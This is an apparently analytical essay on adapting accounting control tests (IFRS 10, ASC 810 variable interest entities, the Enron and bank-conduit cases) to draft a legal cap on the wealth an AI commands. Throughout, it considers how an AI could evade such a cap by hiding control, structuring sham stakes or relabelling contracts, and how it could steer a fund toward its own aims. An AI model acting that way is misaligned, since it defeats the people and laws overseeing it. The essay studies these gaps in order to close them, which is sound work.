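The price of exercising an option or converting debt is important, but it does not alone determine whether an investor has power. In one example, an investor with 30 percent of the votes has a two-year option to buy half of another investor's 70 percent. The exercise price is far above what the shares are worth and should stay there, so the option does not count. In another example, three investors each have a third of the votes, and one also holds debt that it can convert at any time, which would raise its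 share to 60 percent. The conversion price is somewhat above the shares' value, but the investor already has power because the company's business is closely related to its own and it would gain from combining them.

Accountants also consider why the parties agreed to the option. For this reason, the IASB expects that a change in the share price alone would not typically alter their conclusion about who has control. This makes the test a better basis for a cap on what an AI commands than fair value, which can change every day.

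A right must also be usable when decisions need to be made. In one set of examples, a company's next shareholder meeting is eight months away, but shareholders can call a special meeting with 30 days' notice. An investor has an option, deep in the money, to buy most of the shares in 25 days. The investor already has power, because the present shareholders cannot meet before then to change the company's policies. If the investor instead has a forward contract, which binds it to buy the shares in six months, it does not yet have power, because the present shareholders have plenty of time to act first.

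The relevant period therefore depends on how quickly a company can hold a meeting. US disclosure law generally counts any share that a person can acquire within 60 days. If an AI bought an option that always required 45 days' notice, the option would count under the US rule but might not count under IFRS 10 if shareholders could meet in 30 days. Yet the shareholders would know that, two weeks after the meeting, the AI could reverse anything they had decided. A cap would be harder to avoid if it counted every option that an AI could exercise within a longer period, for example a year.

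### When the cap itself forbids the exercise

A right may not be substantive if the law prevents its holder from exercising it. The AASB text gives the example of a foreign investor whom the law prohibits from using its rights. The rule makes sense in accounting, because an investor who cannot vote is not running the company. A wealth cap that used the same rule could exclude the largest options an AI held.

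Suppose the law limits an AI to $50 million, counting both what it owns and the full value of businesses it controls. The AI owns $30 million of bonds and has options to buy two companies at any time for a token price. One company is worth $15 million. The AI could lawfully buy it, so the option is substantive and the assessor counts the company, bringing the total to $45 million. The other is worth $100 million. Buying it would break the cap, so the AI may not exercise the option, the option may not be substantive, and the assessor may have to leave the company out. An option on a company worth up to $20 million would therefore count, but an option on a larger one might not.

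Replacing the prohibition with a fine might not help, because a financial penalty that would deter the holder from exercising a right can also make that right non-substantive. The AI could still sell the option on the $100 million company or wait for the limit to rise.

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the cap requiring the assessor to ignore any barrier the cap itself creates. This could overstate the control of an AI that can neither exercise nor sell its option, so the law might exempt options that are void while the AI holds them and that it cannot transfer. Options that need government approval to exercise would require a separate rule, since accountants told the IASB that they already find these hard to judge.

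### Control with less than half the votes

A minority shareholder has power under IFRS 10 if it has the practical ability to direct the relevant activities unilaterally. Accountants compare its votes with everyone else's and consider how many others would have to cooperate to outvote it. A holder that casts all its votes has a majority of the votes cast whenever turnout is below twice its percentage. The third column of this table applies that arithmetic to the standard's examples.

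| Largest holder | Other holders | Outright majority if turnout is below | Result under IFRS 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 percent | Thousands, none above 1 percent | 96 percent | Power |
| 45 percent | Two with 26 percent each, three with 1 percent each | 90 percent | No power |
| 45 percent | Eleven with 5 percent each | 90 percent | Holdings alone do not settle it |
| 35 percent | Three with 5 percent each, many with 1 percent or less | 70 percent | No power, because recent turnout was 75 percent |

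The two holders with 45 percent get different results because the remaining shares are divided differently. Two large shareholders can easily combine to outvote the first holder, but ten of the eleven smaller shareholders would have to act together to outvote the second.

The 35 percent holder comes very close to control. At 75 percent turnout, the other shareholders cast 40 of every 100 votes in the company, and the holder needs just over 2.5 of those 40, or about one in 16, for a majority. The support of any one of the three 5 percent holders would be enough. If the others voted by tossing coins, as in the earlier example, the largest holder would almost never lose. Under IFRS 10, it still lacks power, even if it has won every vote so far, because it has needed other shareholders to vote the same way.

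This is defensible in accounting, where finding that an investor has power over a company can bring the whole company into the investor's accounts. A cap on what an AI commands could reasonably be stricter. It might count a company once the AI could win a majority with fewer than, say, one in ten of the other votes likely to be cast.

### Practical ability and dependence

If the votes leave the answer unclear, accountants look for evidence that someone runs the business in practice. The strongest kind is that a party can do any of the following without a contractual right to do so:

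- appoint or approve the senior managers
- make the company enter into significant transactions for the party's benefit, or veto changes to them
- dominate the nomination of directors or the collection of proxies

It is also evidence of control if the company's senior managers or most of its directors are related parties of the possible controller, for example if both companies have the same chief executive.

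Accountants give less weight to signs of a special relationship. One sign is that a company relies on another party for much of its funding, for critical technology, or for a licence it cannot operate without. Another is that its managers used to work for that party. A third is that the party's share of the returns is much larger than its share of the votes, as with the Northgate AI, which has 95 percent of the profit and no votes. A large exposure to gains and losses gives a party a reason to seek power, but does not prove that it has any.

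Under IFRS 10, economic dependence does not amount to power without other rights. Otherwise a supermarket might have to include in its accounts every farm that sold it most of a crop. Suppose an insurer runs on an AI's software and borrows most of its money from the AI. If the AI has only the rights of an ordinary supplier and lender, it probably has no power over the insurer under IFRS 10. But if those rights let it withdraw the software at a week's notice, and the insurer would need a year to replace it, the insurer's directors will find it very hard to refuse the AI anything. A cap on AI wealth could count dependence as control when the company could not survive long enough to find an alternative.

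Franchises raise a similar difficulty. A franchisor lets other businesses use its brand and usually sets rules for them. Under IFRS 10, these rules generally count as protecting the brand. The franchisee has chosen to follow them but runs the business for its own account. The less financial support the franchisor gives, and the less it gains or loses from the franchisee's results, the more likely its rights are only protective.

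Some franchisors have much more power than this suggests. Respondents described agreements that let the franchisor set prices, choose suppliers, appoint managers and finance the business. According to the IASB, one national standard-setter had seen investors use the franchise guidance where no franchise existed, to argue that their rights were protective. An AI could try the same argument by calling its management contract a brand licence, so an assessor should judge the contract by the decisions it covers.

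### When the evidence remains unclear

If it is still not clear, after weighing these factors, that a minority shareholder has power, then under IFRS 10 the shareholder does not control the company. The IASB did not want to presume that the largest shareholder has control. Commenters had worried that investors with only 10 or 15 percent of the votes might have to consolidate companies simply because few other shareholders attended meetings. The conclusion can change later, for example if the shareholder proves able to appoint most of the board.

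If a wealth cap used this default, an AI could benefit from limiting the evidence of its control. An AI with irrevocable proxies over 45 percent of a new company's votes would own no shares, and the assessor would have no past meetings from which to judge turnout. Accountants told the IASB that they struggle with newly listed companies for the same reason. The AI would also know far more than the assessor about its dealings with other shareholders.

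The better default depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that the AI has control, *M* the harm from missing it, and *F* the harm from finding control where there is none. Finding control does less expected harm when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). If missing control is four times as harmful as wrongly finding it, the assessor should find control whenever it is more than 20 percent likely. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent.

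The harm from a mistaken finding of control depends mostly on the legal consequence. Forcing an AI to sell a business it never controlled could be expensive for everyone involved, but requiring it to disclose its contracts would cost little. A drafter could therefore presume control above a fixed share of the votes, let the AI rebut the presumption with its records, suspend its votes in the meantime, and require stronger proof before forcing a sale.

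### Variable returns

To have control, a party with power must also have returns that can vary with the performance of the business. The definition is broad enough to include fixed interest on a bond, because the borrower might default, and a fixed management fee, because the business might be unable to pay it. Returns can also include cost savings or access to proprietary knowledge. There is no minimum return, and *IFRS Accounting Standards in Practice 2024/2025*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO, notes that a controller need not receive most of the benefits.

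Almost any paid manager meets this condition, including the AI that runs a $50 billion pension fund for $1 million a year. The exception is a party that gains and loses nothing. The IASB reasoned that such a party cannot benefit from its power and so cannot have control. But an AI might run a newspaper for no pay because it wanted to spread certain opinions, and accountants probably would not call this a return. A cap on what an AI commands should probably drop the condition.

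Finally, the party must be able to use its power to affect its own returns. This requirement distinguishes a controller from an agent, who makes decisions mainly for someone else.

### How consistently accountants apply the test

The IASB reviewed IFRS 10 and two related standards between 2019 and 2022. It received 84 comment letters, and its members and staff took part in more than 35 meetings and other events. The IASB's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 10, IFRS 11 and IFRS 12* (2022) concludes that the standards are working as intended. Most respondents said they could apply the control test, though many said it required judgement. The IASB listed five low-priority matters for possible future work, none of them about how to decide who has control.

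This is good evidence that accountants find the test usable, but it does not show that two accountants with the same facts would agree. BDO told the IASB that countries appear to reach different conclusions about minority shareholders in similar situations because of their regulators' views. Although the IASB had abandoned sharp lines, BDO had also seen regulators and companies turn the figures in the standard's fund-manager examples into "quasi-rules". Under these, less than 22 percent of a fund's variable returns was too little for control, and more than 37 percent was enough.

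A study of 500 Australian entities by Bedford, Bugeja and Nelson, described in the IASB's *Academic literature review update* (2021), also gives some reason for doubt. After IFRS 10 took effect, these entities reported fewer subsidiaries in which they had less than half of the votes, which is surprising for a standard meant to recognize control without a majority. Clients of the four largest audit firms consolidated fewer subsidiaries than other firms' clients, a difference that had not existed before. Companies whose chief executives owned more shares had been less likely to consolidate subsidiaries without a majority, but became more likely to do so.

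These are correlations, and large audit firms have different clients from small ones. The entities also sold more subsidiaries, which may explain part of the decline. Still, the results fit the worry that a judgement about control depends partly on who makes it. An authority enforcing a cap could reduce this problem by publishing its decisions with reasons, so that assessors treated similar cases alike.

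### Amendments and recent questions

BDO lists five amendments to IFRS 10, the last from December 2015, and none of them changed the basic test of control. One created an exception for investment entities, which report many of the businesses they control at fair value instead of consolidating them. A cap that counted only what an AI would have to consolidate could unintentionally leave out businesses covered by this exception, so it would be safer for the cap to count what the AI controls.

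In March 2026 the IFRS Interpretations Committee considered whether a company must reassess control when somebody amends the governing document of a business in a way that could change its relevant activities and the parties' rights. *IFRIC Update March 2026* (2026) reports no disagreement in practice that the company must reassess, and the committee provisionally decided that no new rule was needed. Some commenters thought the answer too obvious to discuss, but South Africa's accounting institute replied that practice still varied for trusts set up under the country's Black Economic Empowerment policy, according to Disclosure Hub's *More on reassessing control* (2026). BDO's *September 2026 IFRIC agenda available* (2026) shows that the question was back on the committee's agenda for September. A cap on AI wealth should therefore require an AI to report such amendments, since an assessor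 cannot consider a change that nobody has disclosed.

A second question concerned a fund in which one investor had put up 99.99 percent of the money. The manager made all the decisions but was only an agent, and the investor could dismiss the manager only for serious failings such as breach of contract. The IFRS Interpretations Committee provisionally concluded in *IFRIC Update June 2026* (2026) that being the only outside investor does not automatically give the investor the manager's decision-making rights, so it is possible that neither controls the fund. If an AI were the manager, a cap that relied on IFRS 10 might attribute the fund to nobody, even though the AI chose every investment.

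## Testing for control under the US rules on variable interest entities

IFRS 10 has one control test for every business, but the US standard, ASC 810, has two. For most companies, accountants look for whoever owns a majority of the votes. But votes don't show who controls a business if its equity is too thin or its shareholders have too little say. Such a business is a variable interest entity (VIE), and accountants use the second test for it. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the US standards, introduced the VIE test after the energy company Enron collapsed. It replaced the core of the test six years later, after banks had found a cheap way around it.

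### From legal entity to primary beneficiary

Accountants always begin with the VIE test, according to *Consolidation* (2024), a guide from the accounting firm EY. In an invented example, Omar sets up a company to buy a $20 million cargo ship. He pays $400,000 for all its shares, and an AI lends the company the other $19.6 million. The loan contract lets the AI choose who charters the ship, set the price and decide when to sell it.

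The test applies only to a legal entity, which BDO's *Control and Consolidation Under ASC 810* (2024) defines as "any legal structure used to conduct activities or to hold assets". Omar's company is one, and so are most partnerships and trusts.

The AI must also have a variable interest, meaning a financial stake whose value changes with how well the business does. A variable interest absorbs gains or losses that something else creates. Here, the ship creates them because charter prices rise and fall, and the loan absorbs some of the losses because the company may be unable to repay it. Shares, guarantees, options, leases, licences and some management fees can also be variable interests. An AI that ran the company without pay and had no other stake would not meet this test, and probably would not meet the one in IFRS 10 either.

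The accountant then decides whether the company is a VIE. Any one of these features is enough:

- The equity is too small to finance the business without further support from parties who would share its losses.
- The shareholders as a group lack power over the activities that matter most to its results.
- Someone protects the shareholders from the losses they would normally bear.
- A contract or the company's own rules cap the shareholders' profits.
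- The votes lack substance, because they are out of proportion to the investors' stakes and the company acts almost entirely for an investor with too few votes.

Omar's company has at least two of them, because the AI makes the important decisions and the equity is only 2 percent of the assets. Under ASC 810, accountants presume that equity below 10 percent of assets is insufficient unless the company can show otherwise. EY's guide lists three ways to do so. The company can show that it is able to finance itself without extra support, that it has as much equity as similar companies that manage without such support, or that its equity exceeds its expected losses. The guide calls the "10% test" a misnomer, and a company with more than 10 percent equity can still be a VIE if its business is risky enough.

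The last feature in the list guards against sham voting rights. Suppose an AI and a human set up a company that buys computing time and supplies it only to the AI. The AI puts up 90 percent of the money but takes 10 percent of the votes. Judged by votes alone, the human would control the company, but because it is a VIE, the accountant has to consider more than votes.

A VIE's primary beneficiary must consolidate it. A party is the primary beneficiary if it has power over the activities that most affect the VIE's results and a share of the losses or benefits that could be significant. The AI qualifies because it decides how the ship earns money and could lose up to $19.6 million. A cap on AI wealth that used this test would count the whole ship. By the same reasoning, some American management companies consolidate medical practices in which they own no shares. Whether the AI uses its power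 for itself also depends on its fees, who can remove it and its related parties.

BDO explains that, as under IFRS 10, a party can have power through rights that it has never used or that take effect only in certain circumstances. At most one party has power, though several may have a significant financial stake. If unrelated parties must agree on every important decision, there may be no primary beneficiary.

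### Gaps in timing and coverage

Accountants judge whether a company is a VIE when their client first becomes involved with it, and reassess it only after certain events, such as a restructuring of its debt. FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009) explains that a company controlled by its shareholders does not become a VIE merely because it loses money.

This rule spares accountants from repeating the analysis after every bad year, but they could miss a lender whose influence grows as a borrower weakens. Suppose an AI lends $7 million to a company with $3 million of equity, and the company then loses all of that equity. The owners still have the votes, but they may do whatever the AI asks in order to avoid bankruptcy. Unless some other event triggers a new assessment, the accountant keeps treating the company as controlled through votes. An assessor would need to check again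 who controls a borrower whenever it came close to default.

The exemptions would also cause problems in a wealth cap. Employee benefit plans, most government bodies and certain money market funds are outside ASC 810 altogether. Most non-profit organizations are exempt from the VIE test, although FASB applies the test to one that a business uses like a VIE to get around the rules. A charitable foundation has no shareholders and can hold a large fortune, so it would be an obvious vehicle for an AI's wealth. A cap should cover foundations from the start, so that the assessor does not have to prove an intention to evade.

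### The fallback to majority voting

If a company is not a VIE, whoever owns more than half of its voting shares usually controls it. In a limited partnership, a partner with more than half of the votes to remove the manager usually has control. A majority owner may still lack control, for example if the company is bankrupt or if other shareholders have a substantive right to take part in its ordinary business decisions.

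A shareholder with a smaller stake can also have control. FASB's examples of how this might arise are a contract, a lease, an agreement with other shareholders and a court decree. None of these would cover a shareholder who wins votes only because other shareholders don't take part. So the 48 percent holder who has power in IFRS 10's example would probably not consolidate the company under the US voting test.

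The gap between the standards is wider for options. Under IFRS 10, accountants count options that are substantive rights, but under the US voting test they normally count only the votes that exist today. According to BDO, however, the present majority owner may not have control if somebody else has an option on a majority of the votes that is deep in the money and exercisable now. The table applies both approaches to options on a majority of a company's shares.

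| Option | IFRS 10 | US voting test |
|---|---|---|
| Exercisable now, at a price far below the shares' value | Counts | May take control away from the majority owner |
| Exercisable now, at a price slightly above their value, by a holder who would gain from combining the businesses | Counts | Probably does not count |
| Exercisable in 25 days, at a price far below their value, when shareholders need 30 days to call a meeting | Counts | Probably does not count yet |
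| Exercisable now, at a price far above their value | Does not count | Does not count |

The AI that lent $30 million to a company could convert the loan into 60 percent of its shares at their current price. If the company is not a VIE, the founder consolidates it under the US test, with 75 percent of the votes. Under IFRS 10, the AI might already have power over the company. The US approach is too narrow for a cap on what an AI commands, because the AI could become the majority owner at any time.

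Options that cap shareholders' profits do not make a company a VIE, either. FASB reasons that anyone who exercises an option or converts a loan becomes another shareholder. This makes sense for options on new shares, but less so for an option to buy out the existing owner at a fixed price. That owner can expect little profit above the price, because the option holder would get nearly all of it.

### How Enron used the 3 percent rule

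The VIE test replaced a cruder convention. In the 1990s, US companies often did business through special purpose entities, which they or their bankers set up for a single task such as owning a building or a pool of loans. A company could keep such an entity off its balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity, supplied at least 3 percent of its capital, and kept that money at risk throughout.

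*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) examines how Enron used this rule. A committee of Enron's own board completed the report two months after the company filed for bankruptcy. Since 1993, Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, had jointly controlled an investment partnership called JEDI. Because neither controlled it alone, Enron did not report JEDI's debts as its own. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out CalPERS for $383 million, but it would then have had to consolidate JEDI unless it found a new partner.

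Enron helped one of its employees, Michael Kopper, form a partnership called Chewco to take CalPERS's place. At first Chewco had no outside equity at all. It borrowed the whole price from two banks, and Enron guaranteed the loans. In December 1997, Enron and Kopper arranged new financing:

| Source of Chewco's money | Amount | Who bore the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Loan from Barclays Bank | $240 million | Enron, which guaranteed it |
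| Advance from JEDI | $132 million | JEDI |
| "Equity loans" from Barclays to the companies behind Chewco's limited partner | $11.4 million | Barclays, except for $6.6 million secured by cash |
| Kopper's investment | About $125,000 | Kopper |

The last two rows add up to about $11.5 million, or 3 percent of the total. The paperwork for the Barclays loans allowed the bank to call them loans while Enron and Chewco called them equity. But Barclays required $6.6 million in cash as security, and JEDI supplied it. Even if the loans counted as equity, no more than $4.9 million, or 1.3 percent of Chewco's capital, was at risk.

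Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, reexamined the deal in late 2001 and concluded that Enron should have consolidated Chewco and JEDI from the beginning. The correction added $711 million to Enron's reported debt for 1997 and between $561 million and $685 million for each of the next three years. It also cut reported profit over the four years by $405 million. Enron filed for bankruptcy less than a month after announcing its restated accounts.

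Powers and colleagues were much less certain about who controlled Chewco. Kopper had transferred his stake in its limited partner to William Dodson, his domestic partner, and accepted some modest limits on his power as manager. Powers and colleagues thought these changes might have been enough to show that Kopper did not control Chewco. Even if he did, he may have been too junior for his control to count as Enron's. So Enron might have legally kept hundreds of millions of dollars of debt off its books if a real outsider had put in another $6.6 million.

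Enron's later vehicles, the Raptors, show another weakness of the 3 percent rule. A partnership run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, supplied their outside equity. The Raptors were supposed to compensate Enron if its investments lost value, but Enron had funded them mainly with its own shares, so it was insuring itself despite the small outside investment. When the shares and the investments fell together, the Raptors could not pay. In the last two quarters of 2000, Enron reported $532 million of pre-tax earnings from the Raptors, more than 80 percent of its total.

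The current rules would exclude most of Chewco's supposed equity. Under ASC 810, equity at risk does not include money an investor borrowed from another party involved with the business. Barclays was Chewco's main lender, so its $11.4 million would not count, leaving at most Kopper's $125,000. A cap on AI wealth needs the same rule, because if Omar had borrowed his $400,000 from the AI, none of the money behind the ship would really be his.

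### The expected-loss test of 2003

FASB responded to Enron with Interpretation No. 46 (FIN 46), which it issued in January 2003 and revised that December. Under FIN 46, a VIE's primary beneficiary was normally the party that absorbed most of its expected losses. If no party did, it was the party that received most of the expected residual returns, the corresponding measure of gains. If no party had a majority of either, "no one consolidates", as Asset Securitization Report's *VIEs and CDOs* put it.

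Expected losses measure how far a business's results might fall below their own average, so a business can have them even if it is not forecast to lose money. Deloitte's *Appendix C — Expected Losses and Expected Residual Returns* describes a business that expects to generate $800,000. A result of $760,000 counts as a shortfall of $40,000, even though the business still brought in cash. To calculate expected losses, the accountant multiplies each shortfall by its probability and adds these amounts together.

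In this example, a VIE's assets will produce 90, 100 or 110, with the probabilities shown. The example leaves out the discounting of future amounts that the rule requires.

| Outcome | Probability | Difference from the average of 100 | Probability times difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 25 percent | −10 | −2.5 |
| 100 | 50 percent | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 25 percent | +10 | +2.5 |

The expected losses and the expected residual returns are both 2.5. A bank that guaranteed the VIE's debts and kept its profits would absorb all of those losses and receive all of those returns, so it would consolidate assets worth about 100.

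The bank could avoid this by selling a note that takes the first 5.2 of any shortfall. If the outcome is 90, the buyer loses 5.2 and the bank loses 4.8. That outcome has a 25 percent probability, so the buyer's expected loss is 1.3 and the bank's is 1.2. The buyer now bears 52 percent of the expected losses and becomes the primary beneficiary. The bank still runs the VIE and collects the whole profit if the outcome is 110, but this does not change the result, because losses took priority over gains. The bank has removed all of the VIE's assets from its accounts by selling a note worth about 5 percent of them.

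Around the time the rule took effect, GlobalCapital's *Expected Loss Notes Could Solve CDO Consolidation Puzzle* reported that accountants and deal designers were working on ways to shift consolidation from banks to hedge funds. Another GlobalCapital article, *Consolidation Of Special Purpose Entities*, called the test "seemingly simple" but hard to implement.

For safe assets, the note could be much smaller. A VIE with $1 billion of highly rated loans might, in a typical year, have a 10 percent chance of losing $1 million and a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $100 million. Its average loss is then $150,000, of which $100,000 comes from the small loss and $50,000 from the large one. A note that absorbs the first $1 million takes about two-thirds of that average. (Measuring from the average result, as the rule required, changes the figures a little but still leaves the noteholder with a majority.)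 If the large loss happens, the noteholder loses $1 million and the bank loses $99 million. The test therefore gave more weight to small, likely losses than to the rare one that could ruin the bank.

### Bank conduits in 2007 and 2008

Conduits were the VIEs that mattered most to banks. They issued commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, to buy assets such as mortgages or customers' unpaid bills. According to the magazine CFO, banks earned fees for supporting conduits, and the financing did not appear on their balance sheets.

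*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) gives the fullest account of what followed, using data on nearly every conduit from 2001 to 2009. Conduits usually held assets for three to five years but borrowed for 30 days or less, so they constantly had to sell new paper to repay the old. Investors bought it because banks guaranteed repayment. The most common guarantee excused the bank if the conduit's assets were in default, but banks defined default so that the paper nearly always fell due before the assets met the definition.

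Under FIN 46, US banks generally had to consolidate their conduits unless they sold notes that absorbed the expected losses. Acharya and colleagues cite an estimate that these notes covered only about 0.1 percent of the conduits' assets. At least 13 banks reported restructuring conduits to avoid consolidation. Citibank restructured two that had issued $93 billion of commercial paper, and left less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet. At 0.1 percent, the notes for $93 billion of assets would have totaled $93 million.

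By July 2007, conduits had $1.3 trillion of paper outstanding. On August 9 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that had invested in mortgage securities. The extra interest investors demanded on conduits' overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points within a day. Many investors refused to renew their loans, and by December the amount outstanding had fallen to $833 billion.

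The outside investors lost very little. Only 2.5 percent of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, and investors covered by the most common type of guarantee got all their money back. The banks bore most of the losses. Acharya and colleagues estimate the banks' losses at $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5 to 15 percent of their value. Share prices also reflected the banks' exposure. In the three days around August 9, a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity lost about 1.1 percent more of its market value than a bank with none.

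The accounting rule was only part of the cause. Banks mainly wanted to avoid capital requirements, which force them to finance part of their assets with shareholders' money. European banks that adopted international accounting standards had to put conduits on their balance sheets, but most of their regulators still did not require full capital for them, so the banks kept sponsoring them. Spain and Portugal did require full capital, and their banks sponsored no conduits. For a wealth cap, an accurate finding of control is useless unless the rule that sets the limit takes it into account.

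### Power and potentially significant stakes

FASB abandoned the majority-of-losses test in June 2009. Since then, the primary beneficiary has been the party with both power over the entity's most important activities and a stake that could be significant. Deloitte describes the change as a shift from quantitative to qualitative analysis. Accountants still sometimes calculate expected losses, however, for example to decide whether an entity has enough equity.

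Selling an expected-loss note no longer helps a bank avoid consolidating a conduit it runs. The note's buyer may have a significant stake but makes no decisions, while the bank chooses the assets and still faces a large loss if they fail. The bank would have to give up either its power or nearly all of its risk. While the change was still a proposal, a law firm predicted in a commentary published on Mondaq (2008) that many conduit sponsors would have to consolidate. Bank of America alone had administered $45.4 billion of unconsolidated conduits in 2004.

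FASB also told accountants to ignore any term that has no substantive effect on who has power or who bears the losses. BDO advises them to look for terms that are unusual in the industry, ask what business purpose they serve and consider whether a court would enforce them. An assessor could ask the same questions about a loan agreement that lets Omar overrule the AI on charters but makes the whole loan repayable the next day if he does.

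### Numbers that start an inquiry

Both failed thresholds were cheap to get around. Chewco needed only $6.6 million more to pass a test that would have let it hide about $700 million of debt, and banks moved conduits off their books using notes worth a thousandth of the assets. An AI subject to a cap would have the same incentive. If it stood to lose control of a $1 billion business, it could easily pay an outsider $1 million to take a stake that satisfied a formula.

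Raising the 3 percent equity requirement would not have solved the problem. With a 10 percent rule, Chewco would have needed about $38 million of outside equity instead of $11.5 million, which is still little compared with the debt. The formulas measured things only loosely connected to control. A small investor could supply 3 percent of the capital, or absorb most of the likely losses, without being able to direct the entity.

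The 10 percent presumption that survives in ASC 810 is a better model. A company with less equity than that must show that it has enough, but having more does not settle the question. A cap could use a number in the same way, by extending the rebuttable presumption for large holders of votes to an AI that supplies more than half of a company's money. An AI that supplies less could still be found to control the company.

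Relying on judgement causes problems here, as it does under IFRS 10, and FASB is not satisfied with the result. It dropped an attempt to reorganize the consolidation rules and asked its staff to research a single model instead, according to CFO Dive. In January 2026 it began a project to define "common control", a term that appears throughout the US rules but has no official definition, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Accounting Board to Tackle Thorny ‘Common Control’ Definition* (2026).

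### Wallets, computing contracts and bare accounts

ASC 810 also leaves out assets that are not in a legal entity. According to BDO, asset pools, company divisions and fiduciary accounts (accounts that one person manages for another) are generally not entities. In doubtful cases, BDO suggest checking whether a structure can sign contracts, open bank accounts, borrow, sue or file tax returns in its own name. No single answer is decisive, and a structure does not have to be registered to count as an entity.

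This limit rarely matters in accounting, because a company already records the assets it holds directly and consolidation only has to add the assets of other entities. But a wealth cap could miss an asset if a human has title to it, an AI directs it and there is no company in between.

Suppose a man opens a brokerage account with $40 million and gives an AI the password, sole authority to trade and the right to spend the profits. The account is in his name, so a count of the AI's own property would not include it. The test for variable interest entities would not cover it either, because there is no entity to consolidate. If he had put the same account into a company, the assessor could have asked who controlled the company.

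A crypto wallet raises the same problem. It consists of secret keys, and whoever has enough of them can move the coins. Some wallets require two of three keys for a transfer. If an AI has two, it can spend everything without asking the person who has the third. However, a wallet is not a legal structure and cannot sign a contract or borrow money. An assessor would have to find out who has the keys and who approved past transfers.

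A computing contract can be worth even more. A company might reserve 10,000 AI chips for a year at $2 per chip per hour, a total of 87.6 million chip-hours, and let an AI decide what to run on them. If the market price rises to $3, the contract is worth about $88 million more than it costs, and the AI directs computing that would sell for about $263 million. The contract belongs to the company, which humans may control in every other respect, so a test of who controls the company would not attribute the computing to the AI.

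The same is true of a division. A company worth $100 billion could let an AI run a $5 billion division, including its budget, staff and asset sales. Under ASC 810, accountants do not treat an ordinary division as a separate entity. They treat part of an entity as separate only if the whole entity is a VIE and the part is a silo, meaning roughly that its assets are the only source of payment for its own debts.

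A cap should therefore apply to any asset, account, contract or business that an AI can direct, whether or not a legal entity holds it. For an account or a wallet, the assessor could ask who can transfer the contents without anyone else's consent, and who can stop a transfer. For computing, the assessor could ask who decides what runs on the machines and who can cut off access. Server logs and records of account permissions would often be better evidence for this than a company's papers.

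## Deciding whether an AI acts for itself, and who acts for the AI

An AI that runs a pension fund for a flat fee and an AI that runs Northgate for 95 percent of the profit both make the important decisions. Accountants would probably conclude that only Northgate's AI is in control. They treat anyone who decides mainly on behalf of others as an agent, and attribute the agent's powers to the people it works for, its principals. A wealth cap that copied this rule could leave out a $50 billion fund because of one clause about who may dismiss the manager.

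### Four factors and a shortcut in IFRS 10

Under the AASB version of IFRS 10, accountants weigh four factors:

- how much discretion the decision maker has
- what rights other parties have to dismiss or overrule it
- the size and terms of its pay
- what else it could gain or lose, for example as an investor

A decision maker is not an agent just because other people benefit from its decisions or because it has a duty to act in their interests. An agent's pay must match the work and follow terms that unrelated parties would normally agree to, but a principal's pay may also meet these conditions.

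If a single party has a substantive right to dismiss the decision maker without cause, the decision maker is an agent and the accountant need not weigh anything else. If several parties have to agree to the dismissal, their right counts for less the more of them there are. Giving Ruth alone the right to dismiss Northgate's AI without cause could therefore take the warehouse out of the AI's total, provided she could really use the right, even if the AI still took 95 percent of the profit.

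The standard applies the factors to several invented fund managers:

| Manager's investment | Pay | Who can dismiss the manager | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of a fund with a narrow mandate | 1 percent of assets | Nobody, though investors can withdraw money within limits | Agent |
| 2 percent of a fund with wide discretion | 1 percent of assets and 20 percent of profits | A majority of investors, only for breach of contract | Agent |
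| 20 percent of the same fund | The same | The same | Possibly a principal |
| 20 percent of the same fund | The same | An independent board that reappoints the manager each year | Agent |
| 35 percent of the equity in a vehicle financed mostly by debt | 1 percent of assets and 10 percent of profits | A majority of many scattered investors, without cause | Principal |

Once the performance fee applies, the manager with a 2 percent investment receives $20 of each extra $100 of profit as a fee and 2 percent of the remaining $80, or $21.60 in total. With a 20 percent investment, the total is $36. These figures are close to the unofficial thresholds of 22 and 37 percent that some regulators and companies have inferred from the examples.

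If the vehicle has $100 million of assets, its equity is only $10 million, and the manager with 35 percent of the equity has invested $3.5 million. Shareholders bear the first losses, so if the assets lose $5 million, the manager loses $1.75 million, half of its investment. This exposure outweighs the other investors' right to dismiss the manager, because they are too scattered to use that right easily.

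Accountants here judge a manager's loyalty by its financial stake. A manager with little at stake will usually serve its investors because it has no strong reason to do anything else. This reasoning is less reliable for an AI that cares about something other than money. An AI on a flat fee could still tilt a $50 billion fund toward companies it wanted to succeed, and accountants applying the four factors might not detect it.

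### Pay and dismissal under the US rules

US accountants first check whether a manager's fee is a variable interest. According to Deloitte's *Decision-Maker or Service-Provider Fees*, it isn't if the fee matches the work, the terms are customary, and the manager has no other interest that would give it more than an insignificant share of the gains or losses. A manager whose only interest is such a fee cannot be the primary beneficiary, however many decisions it makes.

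In one of Deloitte's examples, a fund manager receives 0.5 percent of assets a year plus 20 percent of returns above 5 percent. Investors can end the contract only for gross negligence, fraud or other illegal acts. The fee still does not count, because unrelated investors accepted it and the manager has similar contracts elsewhere. If an AI managed $50 billion on these terms and the fund returned 9 percent in a year, the AI would earn about $650 million. A spending cap would include that money, but a cap on command that copied the US rule would exclude the fund.

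The fee does count if it covers more than the manager's work. Deloitte gives the example of a manager that takes 80 percent of the returns above 5 percent because it sold assets to the fund too cheaply. Another manager earns $120,000 a year for running a building but must pay $50,000 for every month in which occupancy is below 70 percent. It could owe $600,000 if occupancy stayed below that level all year, so it protects the owners from losses as well as working for them.

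Custom is a poor standard for judging AI managers' fees. If most managers charged 60 percent of profits, that fee would become customary. A fee for a new kind of service does not fail the test just because there is nothing to compare it with, so the first AI managers could have considerable freedom over what they charged.

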